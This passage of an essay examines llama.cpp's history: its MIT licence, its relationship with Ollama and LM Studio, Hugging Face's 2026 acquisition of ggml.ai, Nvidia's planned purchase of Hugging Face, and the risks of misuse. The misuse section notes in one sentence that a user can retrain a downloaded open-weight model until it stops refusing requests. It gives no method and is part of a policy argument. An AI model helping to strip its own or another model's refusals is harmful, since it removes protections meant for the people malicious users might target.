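The adoption figures are large but rough. llama.cpp's official website, llama.app, shows 123,500 GitHub stars. A star is a bookmark, so the number leaves out nearly everyone who uses llama.cpp through another application and includes people who starred it but never ran it. The Korean post cites Hugging Face for several million GGUF downloads. That figure counts files, and someone choosing between three sizes of one model may download all three.

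The backends get support from companies as well as from hobbyists who add support for their own machines. By November 2026, six chip makers were supporting the project's automated testing, probably for commercial reasons. Once enough people run llama.cpp, a chip that runs it badly seems inferior, whatever its other merits. The project's popularity can therefore bring in hardware support from companies that have no particular interest in promoting local AI.

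The evidence is thinnest for model makers. llama.app features models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, but that doesn't show who added support for them, and for GPT-OSS the README credits Nvidia, not OpenAI. In February 2026 Hugging Face was still planning to make it "almost 'single-click'" to bring a new model into llama.cpp, so the process wasn't yet that simple. A reader of the announcement asked whether GGUF versions would now come out on the same day as the models, so that reader evidently couldn't rely on same-day releases three years after llama.cpp's release.

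### Ollama and LM Studio

Ollama and LM Studio took their engine, the code that loads a model and computes its output, from llama.cpp and added the parts that most users see. Willison wrote in February 2026 that the packaging and user experience of ggml-based software had "mostly been left to tools like Ollama and LM Studio". ggml-org had released its own app, LlamaBarn, in 2025, but it was a small one that sits in the Mac menu bar.

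The MIT licence only requires such companies to include its text and the copyright notice, which can go in a file that few people ever open. They don't have to pay anything or mention llama.cpp on the screen. If LM Studio's developers make the engine faster, they can keep the improvement to themselves. A company can therefore meet every legal requirement while its users have no idea who wrote the engine, which could easily cause resentment.

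A stricter licence would have solved some of this but reduced llama.cpp's reach. Under the GPL, for example, a developer who distributes a program containing GPL code generally has to release the source of the whole program. LM Studio's makers, who keep their own code closed, would have had to open it or find another engine. Ollama and LM Studio also strengthen llama.cpp without contributing code, since each new user of either adds to the demand for GGUF files. LM Studio Community, Unsloth and a user called bartowski publish such files at several levels of quantization. The files run in any application that supports GGUF, including LM Studio's competitors.

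Leaving ease of use to others also caused technical problems, which Gerganov described in March 2026 when explaining why people struggled to find local models that worked well with coding agents, programs that let a model read and edit files. He wrote that "a long chain of components" connects the task a user types to the result, and that these components are fragile and come from different parties. He attributed most of the trouble to the harness, which gives a model its tools and instructions, and the chat template, which lays out a conversation in the exact format used in the model's training. Occasionally, there were also bugs in inference itself.

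Small errors add up quickly in a chain like this. Suppose a request passes through five components, each of which handles 95% of requests correctly, and the errors are independent:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = about 0.77

Nearly a quarter of requests would go wrong, even though each developer's part almost always works. The figures are invented, but they show why testing each part separately isn't enough and why a user might give up on a good model. Gerganov thought that what people were seeing was very probably "still broken in some subtle way", and that the chain was hard to consolidate because different developers built its parts.

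This is a problem for the reconstructed theory. The licence attracts many independent developers, which spreads the software, but their independence makes the result less reliable. One remedy is for a single organisation to maintain more of the chain, though that means writing more software than a minimal library needs.

### The sale in February 2026

Hugging Face announced on 20 February 2026 that Gerganov and his team were "joining" it. According to ggml.ai's website, Hugging Face acquired the company. The two accounts are compatible, but "joining" is a softer word that leaves out the change of ownership. Neither the announcement nor the website gives a price. Hugging Face could already use the code under the MIT licence, like anyone else. The acquisition gave it the company and, in effect, the working time of the people who know the code best.

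Hugging Face wrote in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) that "not much" would change. Gerganov and his team would still spend all their time on llama.cpp and would have "full autonomy and leadership" over its technical direction and community. The project would stay "100% open-source and community driven". Hugging Face said the deal was meant to give llama.cpp sustainable long-term resources. The two groups already knew each other well because Hugging Face employed two core llama.cpp contributors, whom it named as Son and Alek.

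The company also planned to let model makers move a new model from transformers to llama.cpp with almost no extra work. Most of them publish a model's definition, which describes its layers and how they connect, in transformers, and llama.cpp's developers have to write their own version. The other plan was to make llama.cpp easier for "casual users" to install and run. One reason Hugging Face gave was that local inference was becoming a "meaningful and competitive alternative" to the cloud.

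ggml.ai apparently never sold the commercial extensions it had reserved the right to develop. Its website, updated since the sale to mention the acquisition, still describes them as something the company may develop. The nearest thing to a commercial product came from Hugging Face. Even before the sale, its Inference Endpoints, a paid service that runs models on rented servers, supported GGUF files, according to llama.cpp's README. But customers of that service pay for the servers, not for extra features in the program. ggml.ai therefore raised money, gave its software away and was sold without ever really trying the open-core business model.

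Hugging Face's promises have no time limit, but also no means of enforcement. The announcement doesn't mention a foundation or any other independent body that could hold the company to them. It doesn't name the MIT licence either, and the term "open-source" would also cover the GPL.

Some readers were sceptical. One compared the deal to the takeovers of Trixbox, PC-BSD and FreeNAS, three older open-source projects, and wrote that such takeovers never end well. Another predicted, half joking, that people would one day need a Hugging Face login to quantize a model. The MIT licence is a good defence against this, because anyone could delete the login check and publish the result. It offers less protection if Hugging Face neglects the project, since developers were merging dozens of changes a day into llama.cpp in the first half of 2026 and a fork would need people who could keep that up. Willison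 was optimistic because Hugging Face had been a good steward of transformers. That record seems better evidence than the fate of three projects under other owners, though relying on it assumes that Hugging Face stays independent.

### What changed afterwards

llama.cpp has become easier to install. llama.app offers a one-line installer and describes the program as "AI that lives on your computer". For people who want a coding agent, it lists three commands, which start a model, install a plugin and open an agent called Pi. Hugging Face maintains the plugin, so one company now looks after both the engine and the connection to the harness, two places where Gerganov's chain could break.

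Brethof AI's *llama.cpp server and web UI review*, from a small review site, tested the result in October 2026 on a Linux machine with a mid-range Nvidia card. The installer chose the CUDA build automatically, and the chat page answered in about a second. It needed the least setup of the programs in its group. The reviewer was less pleased that the desktop app is available only for Mac and Windows, and that Linux users face a 744-line help text. This is one reviewer's test on one computer, but it suggests that Hugging Face has kept its promise about ease of use for a fair number of people. It also means that llama.cpp now competes with Ollama and LM Studio for users. In its announcement of the sale, which Willison quotes, Gerganov's team said it would continue "partnering with great downstream projects". That will be harder if llama.cpp's free app becomes good enough to replace them.

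The February plan was to bring models from transformers to llama.cpp. On 22 September, Hugging Face announced the reverse, a way to run llama.cpp's GGUF files in transformers. Transformers could already open a GGUF file, but it expanded every parameter as it loaded, which cancelled the memory saving from quantization. Now the parameters stay compressed. According to the Korean post, this at first worked only on Macs with Apple's own chips and for the Qwen3.5 family of models. The change makes GGUF more useful to researchers, who mostly work in Python, but it does not get new models into llama.cpp sooner.

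Testing was a less visible problem. Each proposed change triggers automated builds and tests, and ggml-org had been running many of them on machines that GitHub provides. GitHub allowed the organisation at most 20 jobs at a time across all its projects, including llama.cpp and whisper.cpp. In the first half of 2026 the queues became so long that the maintainers feared the system would soon be unusable. They cut the number of jobs and planned to move more of them to dedicated machines. Volunteers offered their own computers, including one with an old, idle RTX 2060 graphics card.

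Hugging Face can afford to buy and run dedicated machines more easily than a start-up living on its earliest investment, but the arrangement still makes the project more dependent on whoever owns them. Anyone can copy llama.cpp's code, but they would still need AMD, Intel and Nvidia cards to test it on and money to pay people to read the results. If an owner stopped paying for the machines that test one kind of chip, the backend for that chip would remain in the repository under the MIT licence but slowly stop working. llama.cpp's one-line command also downloads models from Hugging Face by default, so a breakaway project would have to rely on a competitor's servers or find somewhere else to store very large files.

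### Nvidia's planned purchase

These dependencies have mattered more since 3 September, when Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, confirmed that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and continue to support other makers' chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. According to him, the head of Hugging Face had approached Nvidia first.

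Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department is looking into the deal's effect on competition. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that officials want to know whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

llama.cpp is a good example of what could go wrong, although Huang doesn't mention it. One of its main attractions is that it runs well on Apple, AMD and Intel chips, whose makers compete with Nvidia. Nvidia could keep every promise in Huang's post and still put most of the paid developers on the CUDA backend. Nobody would need an Nvidia card to run llama.cpp. It would just run better on one. Hugging Face's promise of full autonomy for Gerganov's team is supposed to prevent this, but Huang doesn't repeat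 that promise, and a new owner could quietly drop it.

There is no sign of this so far. On 26 November, twelve weeks after the announcement, ggml-org released a public dashboard of llama.cpp's speed on AMD hardware, described in *Introducing the llama.cpp benchmark dashboard for AMD Ryzen and Radeon* (angt, 2026). If work on AMD chips slowed down after the sale, the dashboard would be one of the first places to see it. But Nvidia has not yet taken over, so the decision to release the dashboard is weak evidence about what will happen once it does. Nvidia also has reasons to leave llama.cpp alone. It sells graphics cards to people who run models at home, and it would gain little from driving the developers and the other chip makers to a breakaway copy.

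### Other explanations for the spread of local AI

Local AI might have spread without ggml.ai's principles, or even without llama.cpp. Gerganov's history is the best argument for giving Meta much of the credit. He ran GPT-2 on ggml in 2022, and hardly anyone was interested. Six months later he ran LLaMA, a far better model, on a slightly improved version of the library, and llama.cpp became famous within days. In a March 2023 post, Willison mentioned Meta's claim that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA was competitive with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Without a model that good and small enough to fit on a laptop, llama.cpp would have had very little to run.

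Meta's release alone doesn't explain the spread of local AI, because Meta's own program needed an Nvidia card. llama.cpp removed that requirement within about two weeks of Meta's announcement. The demand was obvious, so someone else would probably have done the same before long, but perhaps only for one kind of computer.

Better small models seem to be the main reason that local AI has become useful for serious work. In June 2026 Gerganov called Qwen3.6-27B "a very capable local model for coding tasks". At 4.5 bits per parameter it needs about 15 GB, while the largest LLaMA model of 2023 would need about 37 GB. Also, llama.cpp had been available for almost three years when Hugging Face wrote that local inference was only then starting to compete with the cloud. A faster engine helped, but the quality of the models had changed most. Gerganov runs his models on expensive hardware, an M2 Ultra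 or an RTX 5090, so his experience may not carry over to a cheap laptop.

Hardware makers also deserve some credit. Nvidia helped with GPT-OSS, and Apple created MLX, software for running models on Macs. The Korean post credits both MLX and llama.cpp with making language models on laptops an everyday option. Mac owners would have had a decent alternative if llama.cpp had never existed. Owners of older PCs and less common graphics cards would have had a much harder time, because no chip maker has a reason to write software for other companies' chips.

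Together, these explanations suggest a smaller role for ggml.ai than the reconstructed theory does. Meta largely determined when local AI took off, and the makers of small models determined how useful it became. llama.cpp's contribution was to make the same file run on almost any computer. The MIT licence helps explain why so many applications adopted its file format instead of inventing their own.

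### Misuse

None of the three principles covers misuse. The strongest argument against making open-weight models easy to run is that nobody can undo it. A provider who catches a customer writing malware can close the account. Nobody would notice the same person doing it with llama.app, which advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits", and a user can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing requests. Huang argues that open weights keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies, strengthen cybersecurity, and let hospitals, schools and small firms build on advanced models without training their own. He sells the chips these models run on, but the argument doesn't depend on that. llama.cpp's developers could add that they don't release the models, and that a skilled attacker could run the same ones in PyTorch. That is true, but a one-line installer mostly helps people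 without such skills. A few of them will be malicious, and the harm they can do depends on how capable the models are, so the argument for ignoring misuse was much stronger in 2023, when llama.cpp ran the first LLaMA models, than it is now.
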